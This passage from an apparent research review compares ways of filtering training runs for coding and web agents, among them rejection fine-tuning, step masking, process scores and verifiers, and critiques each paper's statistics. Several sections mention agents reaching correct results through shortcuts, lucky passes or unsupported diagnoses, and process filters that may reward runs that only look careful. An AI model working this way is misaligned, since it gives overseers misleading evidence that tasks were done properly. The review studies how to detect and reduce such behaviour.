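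The team ran each experiment with three random seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices. They then applied a Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether the scores' ranks differ between groups more than chance would explain. The test gave p = .066, meaning that differences at least this large would appear about 6.6% of the time if the cut-off had no effect.

The result misses the usual 5% standard for significance, but that doesn't mean the cut-offs are equally good. With only 12 scores, the test could have missed a real difference. The team's estimated effect size of .52 would mean that the cut-off accounted for about half of the variation in the ranks, although an estimate from so few scores is very imprecise.

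The typical standard deviation between seeds was 1.2 points, so with three seeds per cut-off, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two cut-offs is about 2.7 points. Even if two cut-offs had identical averages, a standard equivalence test couldn't show that their true scores were within two points.

Shen and colleagues also use a rule of thumb that divides a difference by the typical variation between seeds and treats a ratio above 2 as a likely real effect. Here the ratio is 2.9/1.2, or 2.4, yet they take it as confirmation that there is no difference. They found the unverified runs as good as the verified ones or better, so any difference doesn't favour strict filtering. The experiment is good evidence against a large benefit from this filter at this scale, but not against a benefit of a point or two.

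The filter is also weak. It measures agreement with the teacher's own earlier patch, so a faithful copy of a wrong patch still gets a perfect score. The team calls runs with r = 1 "hard-verified", but the code may not have passed any tests. If the filter barely separates good runs from bad ones, the cut-off would make little difference even if bad runs did a lot of harm.

To defend the measure, the team compared 1,036 evaluations on SWE-bench Verified and found that overlap with the human-written fix closely tracked the share of issues solved. But stronger models usually do better on both measures, so this doesn't show that overlap can be used to distinguish a good patch from a bad one on a single task.

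### A collapse without the filter

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports a much larger effect. The project trained GLM-4.6 on its own attempts at long coding tasks, each built from a chain of up to five related changes in a real codebase's history. GLM-4.6 also judged the attempts, scoring each patch from 0 to 1 against the human-written one, and the project kept runs that scored at least 0.8.

The researchers trained one copy of the model with the filter and one without, using 1,181 task descriptions for each. The scores below are percentages.

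| Benchmark | No training | Unfiltered runs | Filtered runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.8 | 9.0 | 61.8 |
| Toolathlon (using many tools) | 15.7 | 0.0 | 14.4 |
| DS-1000 (data science code) | 52.2 | 32.2 | 54.4 |
| τ²-bench retail (customer service) | 67.5 | 56.8 | 63.2 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.9 |
| Average | 40.5 | 20.5 | 42.1 |

The paper doesn't report the spread of these scores, but ordinary variation between seeds couldn't plausibly explain a gap of 21.6 points. It could explain the filtered model's 1.6-point gain over the untrained one, so in this experiment the filter mainly kept training from harming the model. The 1.6-point gain comes entirely from SciCode, where the score rose from about 4 to 11 of 65 problems. On the other four benchmarks, the filtered model averaged 0.6 points below the untrained one.

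Wrong solutions alone probably don't explain the fall from 60.8% to 9.0%. An agent that only learned some bad coding habits should still fix many of the issues it could fix before. The model may have lost a basic skill, such as calling tools correctly or submitting its work, but the reported scores aren't enough to confirm this.

Failed runs are probably only one of several kinds of training data that harm GLM-4.6. Its score on SWE-bench Verified fell to 40.4% after training on 66,000 SWE-smith runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to 16.6% after training on 2,786 of the project's own runs on single code changes.

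When a patch scores below 0.8, the agent also receives feedback from the judge on what is wrong and can try again up to three times. Some accepted runs may therefore show the agent correcting a mistake after feedback. If the unfiltered runs lacked this feedback, the experiment measured the combined effect of feedback and filtering.

### Training on a quarter of the pool

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, separated the effect of choosing better runs from the effect of training on fewer. They collected 16,000 coding runs on a basic Linux system without each project's dependencies or test setup. Skipping that setup saves a lot of engineering work but leaves no tests for filtering the runs.

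Dockerless presents a verifier of the same name, which is trained to inspect the code instead. It reads the issue, a reference patch and the agent's patch, and writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else it might break. For each question, a sub-agent searches the project's files for evidence. The verifier then scores the agent's patch between 0 and 1. On runs from SWE-bench Verified, its AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for the best earlier open verifier tested.

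A patch for the plotting library matplotlib, one of the paper's examples, also shows the weakness of matching text. It passed the tests but was written differently from the reference. A text-similarity measure gave it 0.468, while Dockerless gave it 0.996.

The team ranked all 16,000 runs by score and trained Qwen3.5-9B on the top 4,000. For comparison, they also trained it on the whole pool, on a random 4,000, and on 4,000 runs collected in full test environments. The table shows the percentage of issues solved on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual (which covers other programming languages), and SWE-bench Pro.

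| Training data | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| All 16,000 runs | 58.8 | 41.3 | 31.9 |
| Random 4,000 | 58.2 | 44.3 | 32.0 |
| Top 4,000 | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| 4,000 from full environments | 60.0 | 48.3 | 33.9 |

Training on the whole pool did not improve the agent on any benchmark. Training on the top 4,000 runs beat training on a random 4,000 by 2.4, 3.4 and 3.3 points. On Multilingual, the top 4,000 beat the whole pool by 6.4 points, but the random 4,000 also beat it by 3.0, so nearly half of the gain may come from training on fewer runs rather than better ones.

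Zeng and colleagues don't report how much their scores vary. The 2.4-point gap on SWE-bench Verified is 12 of 500 issues, which on its own could easily be noise. The results on three benchmarks agree, which makes a real effect more likely. But each row of the table describes one trained model, so a lucky training run could have raised all three of its scores.

The top 4,000 may also contain a different mix of tasks. Ranking the whole pool by score favours issues that the agent often solves, and probably those whose patches are easy to verify. The experiment shows that this selection helped, but not that removing failures was the reason.

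### Easy and hard terminal tasks

Terminal tasks with executable tests give a result between these extremes. In *Terminal-Universe*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used public records of agents' sessions to rebuild the files those agents had worked on. Language-model agents then wrote new tasks and tests for the rebuilt projects. Qwen3.7-Max attempted the tasks, and the team trained Qwen3.5-27B on the resulting runs.

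Each task in the first set involved one project. In the second set, the agent had to study another project and reproduce one of its features, which took about 1.6 times as many turns. Qwen3.7-Max passed the tests on 72.3% of the one-project tasks and 49.2% of the two-project tasks. The table shows scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with the spread over six attempts.

| Task set | Training data | Number of runs | Score |
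|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 46.2 ± 3.9 |
| One project | All runs | 35,100 | 56.0 ± 3.3 |
| One project | Passing runs | 25,400 | 56.4 ± 2.6 |
| Two projects | All runs | 7,100 | 53.2 ± 2.1 |
| Two projects | Passing runs | 3,500 | 55.4 ± 2.7 |

Filtering added 0.4 points on the easier set and 2.2 on the harder one, both within the reported spread. If the spreads are standard deviations, the standard errors of these differences are about 1.7 and 1.4 points, so neither result is clear evidence of a benefit. The six attempts appear to test a single trained model, in which case the spread doesn't include variation between training runs.

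Wu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more for harder tasks, but their experiment gives little support for this. The benefits of filtering on the harder and easier sets differ by only 1.8 points, with a standard error of about 2.2. The conclusion is still plausible, because failures made up about half of the harder set and only 28% of the easier one.

Filtering still shortened training, since it used half as many runs on the harder tasks and produced an agent at least as good, within the noise. Generating all 7,100 runs took the same amount of computation either way.

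The same team was less strict with longer sessions, where they kept failed rounds if the agent recovered later. In these sessions, which the team built, a simulated user makes a series of requests, and tests check the agent's work after each one. Of the 3,079 sessions they kept, 69.6% contain a failure that the agent repaired. Discarding those sessions would have removed examples of how to recover from a mistake.

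### Who produced the failed runs

Failures may do less harm when they come from a stronger model. Suppose a model trains on all of its own runs, good and bad. At the start of training, the new policy equals the old one, and the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{old}}}\big[\nabla\log P_\theta(\tau)\big] = \sum_\tau \nabla P_\theta(\tau) = \nabla \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

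Because the probabilities of all possible runs always add up to 1, training a model on its own unfiltered runs does not, on average, push it in any direction. Any change comes from chance features of the sample. When a model is trained on its own runs, all of the useful signal therefore comes from the filter.

A teacher's unfiltered runs can improve a student because the teacher behaves differently from the student. A student that imitated these unfiltered runs perfectly would match the teacher's success rate, so removing the failures should matter more as the student approaches that rate.

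The four experiments are roughly consistent with this account. The scores in this table are on SWE-bench Verified, except those from *Terminal-Universe*, which used Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| Experiment | Score of the untrained student | Source of the runs, and its score | Benefit of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SERA* | 24.4 | GLM-4.5-Air, 50.5 | None found |
| *Terminal-Universe* | 46.2 | Qwen3.7-Max, 74.5 | 0.4 and 2.2 points |
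| *Dockerless* | 59.6 | Unnamed model | 2.4 points over a random sample |
| *daVinci-Agency* | 60.8 | The model itself | 52.8 points |

The students in *SERA* and *Terminal-Universe* still performed well below their teachers and could learn much from the teachers' typical behaviour. In *daVinci-Agency*, the teacher and student were the same model. The *Dockerless* paper doesn't name the model that generated its pool of runs. If it was Qwen3.5-9B itself, the algebra predicts the lack of improvement from training on all 16,000 runs.

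By this algebra, training on unfiltered runs should leave the model roughly unchanged, but in *daVinci-Agency* it cut the model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 52 points. The formula covers only the first step and assumes an unlimited supply of runs, whereas *daVinci-Agency* made two passes over a small set of very long ones. It also collected the runs in different harnesses from the one used for the SWE-bench test. The filtered runs share these features, though, so something specific to the rejected runs must also have contributed.

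*Terminal-Universe* also tests the quality of the raw pool more directly. The team trained one model on 35,800 of the original public runs and another on Qwen3.7-Max's new attempts at the same tasks, without filtering either set for success. The model trained on the original runs scored 40.3 ± 2.1, below the untrained model's 46.2, while the one trained on the new attempts scored 52.9 ± 1.4. Changing the model that produced the runs thus made a difference of 12.6 points, far more than filtering did in the same project.

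Shen and colleagues offer a related explanation for their result. They suggest that early in training, an agent mostly learns general skills, such as navigating a project and turning a request into an edit, which a failed run can also demonstrate. Correct code may become important once the agent has mastered these skills, but the researchers couldn't test this at their scale.

### The cost of a smaller training set

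A filter also has to make up for the data it removes. *SERA* gives an idea of how much that data is worth. With GLM-4.5-Air as the teacher, the student's average score rose with the size of the training set:

| Runs | 400 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 7,400 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.5 | 38.9 | 39.7 | 44.0 | 46.6 |

Each doubling of the number of runs added about 2.5 points on average. At that rate, discarding half of the runs loses about 2.5 points, so filtering helps only if the higher quality of the remaining runs adds more than that.

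This affects how we read the *Terminal-Universe* result, in which the filtered set for the easier tasks had 28% fewer runs and still did as well as the full one. In another experiment from the same project, 17,600 one-project runs with one attempt per task scored 53.2, and twice as many scored 56.0. Interpolating between those scores suggests that 25,400 unfiltered runs would have scored about 54.7. The same number of passing runs scored 56.4, so the advantage at equal size may be nearer 1.7 points than the observed 0.4. This estimate is rough because the scores have spreads of three or four points.

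Filtering would have to help even more to make up for the discarded runs if each came from a different task. In *Terminal-Universe*, doubling the number of environments raised the score by 2.8 points, while adding a second solution to each existing task raised it by only 0.7, so discarding the only run on a task loses more than discarding one of several.

Variation between seeds makes these small differences hard to measure. In *SERA*, training on 4,200 runs with three different seeds gave scores of 40.6, 45.8 and 39.0. A researcher who had tried only the second seed would have concluded that 4,200 runs work better than 7,400. Shen and colleagues advise readers to be sceptical of differences under three points, and most of the filtering effects described here are smaller than that.

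### Choices that mattered more

Some other decisions about the training data had larger effects. In *SERA*, the teacher writes out its reasoning before each action. Training on 4,200 runs with that reasoning gave 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points across three seeds. Keeping only the tool calls gave 23.0%, slightly below the untrained model. The paper gives no spread for the second score, but the 18-point gap is far larger than the usual variation between seeds.

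The choice of shortened runs also mattered. Many runs exceeded the 32,768-token limit, and the team cut off their ends. They compared three sets of 3,000 first-rollout runs:

| Runs used | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Complete runs within the limit | 40.6 ± 0.7 |
| Shortened runs that lost the fewest steps | 43.0 ± 1.9 |
| Random shortened runs | 37.5 ± 0.5 |

The gap between the two kinds of shortened runs was statistically significant (p = .009). Runs that lost only their last few steps did better than complete ones, perhaps because they came from harder tasks and lost little except routine submission steps. The evidence for that advantage is weaker because the best amount to cut varied across seeds. Cai and colleagues found that adding shortened runs made their agent worse, which fits the result for random ones.

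Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues tested many more such choices in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (2026). For their OpenThoughts-Agent project, they ran over 100 controlled experiments on training data for coding and terminal agents. In each experiment on supervised data, they trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 runs and usually changed one part of the process. They tested the trained models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and OT-TBLite (100 easier terminal tasks), with three attempts at each task.

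The source of the tasks mattered most. Across 95 sources, scores on the SWE-bench sample ranged from 0% to 32%. Artificial bugs from SWE-smith were best for that benchmark. Questions from a computer-help forum were best for Terminal-Bench 2.0, with a score of 10.9% compared with 6.4% for SWE-smith. Combining the best four sources gave a better balance than using only the top one.

The choice of teacher also had a large effect, and the strongest model was the worst teacher. Agents trained on runs by GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 11.9% across the three benchmarks, compared with 18.2% for those trained on runs by the older and weaker GLM-4.7. This suggests that success isn't what makes a run useful for training, since a model that solves more tasks should then be the better teacher.

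For the runs themselves, the team compared three simple filters that don't check whether the agent succeeded:

| Filter | SWE-bench sample | OT-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop runs with fewer than five turns | 29.0 | 19.1 | 11.6 | 19.9 |
| Drop runs that hit the time limit | 26.7 | 18.0 | 10.5 | 18.4 |
| Drop runs by sub-agents | 23.0 | 17.3 | 10.9 | 17.1 |

The five-turn rule beat the other two filters on all three benchmarks. Longer runs also contain more text to learn from, but the team reports that the advantage remained when the training sets had the same number of tokens. The comparison did not include unfiltered runs, so it doesn't show how the rule compares with no filtering.

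Raoof and colleagues describe their final training set as 100,000 runs by GLM-4.7 with at least five turns each, without mentioning any check that the runs succeeded. Qwen3-32B trained on this set scored 54.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It averaged 44.8% over seven benchmarks, compared with 40.9% for the best earlier model of its size with open training data. The comparison doesn't include a success filter, so it doesn't show whether one would have helped.

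The five-turn rule could even keep more failures than successes in some pools, since agents often take longer on tasks they fail. It probably works by removing runs in which the agent gave up early or did almost nothing. A success filter also removes most of those runs, so part of the filter's benefit may come from that rather than from removing more substantial attempts that failed.

### Success rewards after imitation

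If correctness matters more once an agent has basic skills, rewarding success should help most at a later stage. Raoof and colleagues have some indirect evidence on this. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, with test results as the reward, and compared models with and without a first stage of supervised training.

| Training of the 8B model | SWE-bench sample | OT-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average |
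|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| SFT only | 23.7 | 14.8 | 6.7 | 15.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 35.7 | 16.0 | 13.5 | 21.7 |

The supervised stage used GLM-4.7's runs on SWE-smith tasks. Reinforcement learning then added 6.6 points to the average, compared with 0.9 for the model that had skipped the supervised stage. A model that almost never succeeds has few successful runs to learn from. But reinforcement learning also uses failed runs and keeps collecting new runs, so this comparison doesn't test filtering alone.

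The result also depended on the practice problems. Across eight sources of problems, the average score ranged from 14.1%, slightly below the model's starting point of 15.1%, to 21.7%. Repeated runs of the same experiment varied by about two points. The best source was a set of short programming exercises, each requiring a single Python function, with automatically generated tests. The team reports that training on them replaced long loops of searching with a shorter routine of exploring, editing and submitting.

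The team concludes that lightly trained models gain more from reinforcement learning than heavily trained ones. The comparison above doesn't establish this, because it doesn't test reinforcement learning on a stronger supervised model. On the wider set of seven benchmarks, the two-stage 8B model averaged 27.9%, about the same as the 27.4% of an 8B model trained only by imitation on 100,000 runs. On the full SWE-bench Verified, the imitation-only model scored higher, with 38.9% compared to 31.9%.

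In *Dockerless*, Zeng and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to the model they had trained on the top 4,000 runs. With the verifier's scores as rewards, the model's results rose from 60.6% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 47.7% to 50.0% on Multilingual, and stayed about the same on Pro. With rewards from executed tests, it reached 62.4% on Verified, 51.3% on Multilingual and 35.7% on Pro. The gains were much smaller than those Raoof's team found, but this model could already solve most of the issues in SWE-bench Verified before any of the training.

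## Should the filter judge whole runs or single steps?

A test suite gives one verdict on a whole run, so ordinary RFT trains on either all of the run's steps or none of them. If a run passes despite bad steps, because the agent repaired its mistake or the mistake didn't matter, RFT trains the agent to copy those steps too. It also throws away thirty sensible steps if one bad edit after them makes the run fail.

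Whole-run filtering makes harmful actions rarer over many runs, but most training sets contain few runs per task. It also can't remove a mistake that the agent always repairs, because such a mistake doesn't lower the chance of success.

### A ten-step run

Suppose a coding agent works on a bug in ten steps. The last two columns give the number of tokens the model writes at each step and a critic's label for the step.

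| Step | Action | Tokens | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the error message | 60 | Good |
| 2 | Open a file that mentions it | 40 | Good |
| 3 | Edit that file, which is the wrong one | 200 | Harmful |
| 4 | Run the tests, which fail | 40 | Good |
| 5 | Work out why, and undo the edit | 100 | Good |
| 6 | Open the right file | 40 | Good |
| 7 | Open the same file again | 40 | Unnecessary |
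| 8 | Rewrite the faulty function | 250 | Good |
| 9 | Run the tests again | 40 | Good |
| 10 | Submit | 30 | Good |

The run contains 840 tokens that the model wrote. Now consider two endings. In one, the final patch passes the hidden tests. In the other, the rewrite in step 8 overlooks a case and the patch fails, so step 8 is harmful too. The schemes differ in how many of the 840 tokens count towards the loss:

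| Scheme | Tokens trained on if the run passes | Tokens trained on if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Train on every run | 840 | 840 |
| Ordinary RFT | 840 | 0 |
| Mask harmful steps in failed runs only | 840 | 390 |
| Keep successes only, and mask their bad steps | 600 | 0 |

Under ordinary RFT, the wrong edit makes up nearly a quarter of what the model learns from the passing run. If the run fails, RFT discards the sound search and the correct recovery along with the faulty rewrite. Step Rejection Fine-Tuning uses the third scheme, and the WebSTAR project uses the fourth.

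### What a pass conceals

*WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) trained web agents on runs by OpenAI's computer-use model. That model attempted each of 1,326 queries 16 times, and GPT-4o judged 13,338 of the runs successful. Then o4-mini graded every action from 0 to 10. It reviewed the recent screenshots, considered whether the action helped, proposed three alternatives, and lowered the score if any of them was strictly better. Fewer than half of the steps in the successful runs scored above 5, the threshold for counting as correct.

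That figure reflects a strict definition. The grader marks down a step for scrolling when the answer is already on the screen, even though the scrolling does no harm. When Slinko and colleagues had a critic flag only steps that hinder progress, it flagged 4.1% of the steps in successful coding runs. Some of the web runs may also have failed, since GPT-4o chose them from the record, and a similar judge accepted about half of the bad runs in Rosset's tests. But people who graded 100 of the steps rated 52 as good, compared with 47 for o4-mini, so the grader's severity doesn't fully explain the figure.

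Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027), in *DataTrace*, measured a different defect, correct answers without evidence. Their agents look for the cause of a fault in a data pipeline, such as an outdated exchange rate that makes a revenue figure wrong. The researchers plant most of these faults, so they know which tables and files connect the cause to the symptom. They call a correct diagnosis unsupported if the agent inspected less than half of that path. On average, seven proprietary models found the cause 48% of the time, and 18% of their correct diagnoses were unsupported, with a range of 15% to 23% across models.

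All 75 unsupported diagnoses came from tasks where the fault produced an explicit failure, such as an error message. When the fault only made a number wrong, all 105 correct diagnoses had enough evidence. Agents probably took a shortcut by reading the cause from the error text, which for some faults names the column at fault.

The share of correct diagnoses counted as unsupported depends on how much of the reference path agents must cover. In a larger pool of 20,026 attempts, it was 31% when agents had to cover 30% of the path and 70% when they had to cover 60%. An agent can also reach the answer by a valid route that the reference path omits. Kwok and colleagues cite AgentLens, an audit of coding agents in which 0.5% to 23.2% of test-passing runs, depending on the model, reached the patch through chaotic or unverified work.

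### Learning from failed runs

Step Rejection Fine-Tuning (SRFT), the method that Slinko and colleagues propose, gives each step its own weight in the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{t} w_{i,t}\,\log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})$$

Every step of a successful run gets a training weight of 1. For a failed run, a critic model sketches the shortest correct solution, compares each step with it, and labels the step good, unnecessary or harmful. Only harmful steps get a weight of 0. The critic isn't told whether the run passed.

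The team took 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs from the public SWE-smith collection, used Claude 4 Sonnet as the critic, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They tested each model seven times on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training data | Runs | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% |
| Failed runs | 5,000 | 28.5% |
| Failed runs, harmful steps masked | 5,000 | 29.7% |
| Successful runs (ordinary RFT) | 5,000 | 30.9% |
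| All runs | 10,000 | 28.5% |
| All runs, harmful steps masked in failures (SRFT) | 10,000 | 32.2% |
| All runs, harmful steps masked everywhere | 10,000 | 29.4% |

Compared with training on all 10,000 runs, RFT gains 2.4 points and SRFT gains 3.7, which is 1.3 more than RFT. More surprisingly, a model trained only on failed runs made 90% of the improvement that RFT made. This fits the suggestion in *SERA* that failed runs can also teach general skills.

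SRFT's 1.3-point advantage over RFT is small relative to the noise. The team's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 2.3 points, but two models that differ only in their training seed differ by 1.1 points on average, even after seven tests each. The team repeated the training only for the failed-run comparison, with three unmasked models and two masked ones, and found that masking added 1.1 points, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.8. The evidence that masking makes failed runs more useful is therefore stronger than the evidence that SRFT beats RFT. RFT and SRFT also solved the same share of issues, 45.8%, at least once in seven attempts, which suggests that SRFT made the agent more consistent but didn't increase the share of issues it could solve.

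The critic was also fairly inaccurate. On 444 steps that the team labelled by hand, only 60% of its "harmful" flags were correct, and it caught just 28% of the harmful steps. In the training data, it flagged 7.1% of the steps in failed runs. If the same error rates apply there, about 15% of those steps were harmful, as were more than one in ten of the steps that the model learned from after filtering. The team argues that imperfect filtering works better than keeping every step or discarding every failed run, and their results support this. A better critic might improve the results further.

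### Why the mistakes stay in the record

Masking removes a mistake from the loss but leaves it in the history. In the ten-step run, the model doesn't learn to write the wrong edit in step 3, but it does learn to work out why the tests failed and undo the edit in step 5, given a history that contains the edit and the failure. The agent will make its own mistakes in use, and a training set of flawless runs would contain no examples of how to recover from them.

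Deleting the mistake would spoil the example, because the tests in the record would then fail for no visible reason and the agent would undo an edit it had never made. Slinko and colleagues describe another method, STeP, in which a teacher model adds a reflection and a correction to the record after each error. The teacher has to do this while the run is in progress, whereas SRFT can work on runs that developers already have.

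Masking a mistake, like discarding a failed run, doesn't train the model to avoid it. That requires a method that uses negative examples, such as training on preference pairs.

The argument about recovery is plausible, but the main experiments compare masking with training on every step, not with deleting the bad steps, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from learning to recover and how much from copying fewer errors.

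### Masking steps in successful runs

In the SRFT experiment, masking harmful steps helped with failed runs but hurt when extended to successful ones. Masking them in both gave 29.4%, 2.8 points below SRFT, even though the critic flagged only 4.1% of the steps in successful runs. The paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps successful runs contain fewer harmful steps, so a larger share of the critic's flags there are wrong.

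He and colleagues found a large benefit from the same idea. They trained on successful web runs with and without the steps that scored 5 or less. Masking those steps reduced the steps in the loss from 97,000 to 46,000 and raised the average success rate on ten websites from 29.9% to 39.6%, with gains on every site. The web runs had far more to remove than the coding runs, which may be why the two projects got different results.

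The exact cut-off mattered little as long as it removed the worst steps. With 100,000 training steps each, a cut-off of 2 gave a success rate of 29.7%, while cut-offs of 4, 5, 6 and 8 gave between 40.2% and 43.3%. A high cut-off rejects more steps, so the developers need more rollouts to fill the same training set.

These scores also come from GPT-4o, which judged both the training runs and the final tests. If it tends to accept a certain kind of failed run, the error affects both. That could inflate all the success rates, though it doesn't obviously favour the masked model.

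*SWE-Prime* applies the idea to coding runs but judges groups of steps. Whether opening a file is useful depends on what the agent does with it, so a language model first groups consecutive steps that serve one purpose, such as tracing where the code uses a function. It then scores each group from 0 to 10 based on how much it contributes to the fix, how clearly it shows evidence leading to action, and whether it includes risky behaviour. Groups that score below 7 stay in the history but don't count in the loss.

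Before this masking, the method selects whole runs. It gives each successful run five scores between 0 and 1 and averages them:

- whether the agent looked at the code before its first edit and ran a check after its last one
- how its rate of successful tool calls ranks among all the runs
- whether it avoided repeating the same call twice in a row
- whether it avoided finding the answer in the project's version history before editing
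- how closely the patch kept to the size of the reference patch, in files and in lines

To keep the tasks varied, the method groups similar issues and takes the best runs from each group. The result is a tenth of the 32,161 successful runs. The researchers fine-tuned three models with about 30 billion parameters each and tested them on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training data | Qwen3-30B | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
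|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 40.4 | 44.8 |
| All successful runs | 36.8 | 41.4 | 51.0 |
| Random 10% | 26.6 | 39.6 | 41.2 |
| Best 10% | 34.6 | 43.6 | 50.2 |
| Best 10%, low-scoring groups masked | 39.6 | 51.4 | 53.2 |

Training on the best tenth beat training on a random tenth by 4 to 9 points, but on two of the three models it still scored below training on the full set. Masking added another 3 to 8 points, which put the small set ahead of the full set on all three models. The complete method also beat the full set on SWE-bench Pro, by 2.1 to 3.7 points.

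The choice of cut-off raises a doubt about the size of the effect. The researchers tuned it with Qwen3-Coder-30B on SWE-bench Verified, where a cut-off of 7 gave 53.2%. Cut-offs of 5, 8 and 9 gave 46.8%, 49.6% and 47.0%, all below the 50.2% without masking. A cut-off of 5 removes less than a cut-off of 7, so its score should be closer to the unmasked score. Either the method is unusually sensitive to the cut-off, or scores vary by several points between training runs and the researchers picked a cut-off whose run happened to score high. The other five combinations of model and benchmark are a fairer test because the researchers kept the settings fixed, and the complete method came first in all five.

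### Choosing whole runs by how the agent worked

Developers can also leave the steps alone and use the quality of the work to rank successful runs. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, built a benchmark of 320 office, legal, travel and other everyday tasks that scores both the result and the process. For each turn, a language model follows a task-specific scoring guide to rate four qualities: whether the agent is pursuing the right goal (g), its efficiency (e), its use of information (i), and whether it checks its results (v). The score for a turn is

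$$s = g\,(0.4\,e + 0.4\,i + 0.2\,v)$$

so a turn that pursues the wrong goal scores zero however efficient it is. The process score for a run is the average over its turns. An attempt passes only if its task score is at least 0.75 and its process score at least 0.60. The team puts the share of lucky passes, which meet only the first condition, at 21.2%. In one of them, the agent got a perfect task score after spending turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches.

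To test the process score as a filter, the team collected about 20,000 runs from three other benchmarks. They fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on either 5,000 randomly chosen successful runs or the 5,000 successful runs with the highest process scores. Each model then made three attempts at 229 tasks.

| Model | Training data | Tasks passed at least once | Average task score | Average process score |
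|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | None | 26 | 0.285 | 0.202 |
| 14B | Random successes | 34 | 0.326 | 0.247 |
| 14B | Top successes | 44 | 0.410 | 0.372 |
| 30B | None | 44 | 0.439 | 0.311 |
| 30B | Random successes | 57 | 0.479 | 0.363 |
| 30B | Top successes | 73 | 0.569 | 0.517 |
| 80B | None | 52 | 0.505 | 0.348 |
| 80B | Random successes | 67 | 0.551 | 0.407 |
| 80B | Top successes | 86 | 0.637 | 0.569 |

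The passes are almost certainly counts rather than percentages, though the paper doesn't label them as either. A pass rate of 86% would put the 80-billion-parameter model well ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, which leads the main ranking on the same tasks with 76.4% and has a much higher task score than the smaller model. If the passes are counts, the improvements of 10, 16 and 19 tasks over random selection are about 4, 7 and 8 percentage points.

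Even these numbers are partly circular, because a pass requires a good process score and the same kind of score selected the training runs. The task score is better evidence because it depends on the result, not the process score. It was 0.08 to 0.09 higher than with random selection at all three sizes, about twice the gain from training on random successes. Another concern is that some test tasks were adapted from WildClawBench, which also supplied training runs, so both trained models could have benefited from the overlap.

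*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds of filter. Its agents have five hours to improve a small language model. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 100 means matching the developer's own instruction-tuned version. The outcome filter drops runs whose final model is no better than the original. The behaviour filter drops runs in which the agent shows known bad habits, such as repeatedly changing the training recipe without studying the failures.

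| Filter | Score | Settings improved, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 30.66 | 7 |
| Outcome only | 26.13 | 8 |
| Both | 53.29 | 9 |

The two single filters are too close to rank, since each did better on one of the two measures. The advantage of combining them is much larger than the gap between them, but more than half of the gain over the behaviour filter alone comes from one tool-use benchmark, which makes up three of the twelve settings. The experiment is a reason to try both filters together, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the benefit.

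### Screening actions during the run

Masking and ranking work on finished runs, whereas *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps poor steps out of the record while the agent works. At each step, the policy proposes several actions, and a judge model scores them against four equally weighted written criteria: following a sensible workflow, gaining information, planning strategically and avoiding errors. The harness executes only the highest-scoring action. The finished run enters the training set only if its patch passes the tests.

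A second version compares stretches of five or seven steps, together with their results. Differences between single actions are often slight, so longer stretches may be easier for a weaker judge to compare. But a bad habit can continue until the next comparison.

The team fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model on 500 successful runs from each method. The model solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified before training and 36.6% after ordinary RFT. Choosing among three actions at each step raised the score to 39.3%, and choosing among five raised it to 42.6%. Comparing stretches gave 40.2% and 40.5%. A single test on 500 issues has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the smallest gains could be due to chance, but all four versions beat ordinary RFT.

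In another experiment, the judge improved the policy despite being the weaker programmer. It could solve 43% of the issues by itself, while the policy could solve 48.0%. Ordinary RFT lowered the policy's score to 46.8%, but having the judge choose among three actions raised it to 50.6%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to checking being easier than solving. Their judge also had a considerable advantage because it could read the reference patch.

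That advantage carries a risk. Suppose three candidate actions open three different files, and nothing in the history indicates which file contains the bug. A judge with the reference patch can pick the right file, and the student then learns to open it without a reason, just as it would from a lucky guess. The scorer in *SWE-Prime* also gets the reference patch, but it is instructed to judge whether the information available at that step supported the action. Neither project measures how often hindsight affects the choice.

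### Style without substance

A process filter can reward runs that only look careful. If running a test earns a high score, the filter may favour agents that run tests and ignore the results. In Huang's experiment, however, the agent trained with five candidates per step solved more issues than the one trained with ordinary RFT. It also ran tests on 87.8% of issues instead of 81.7%, and needed 32.0 turns instead of 35.2. ClawTrack's higher task scores are similar evidence against this concern.

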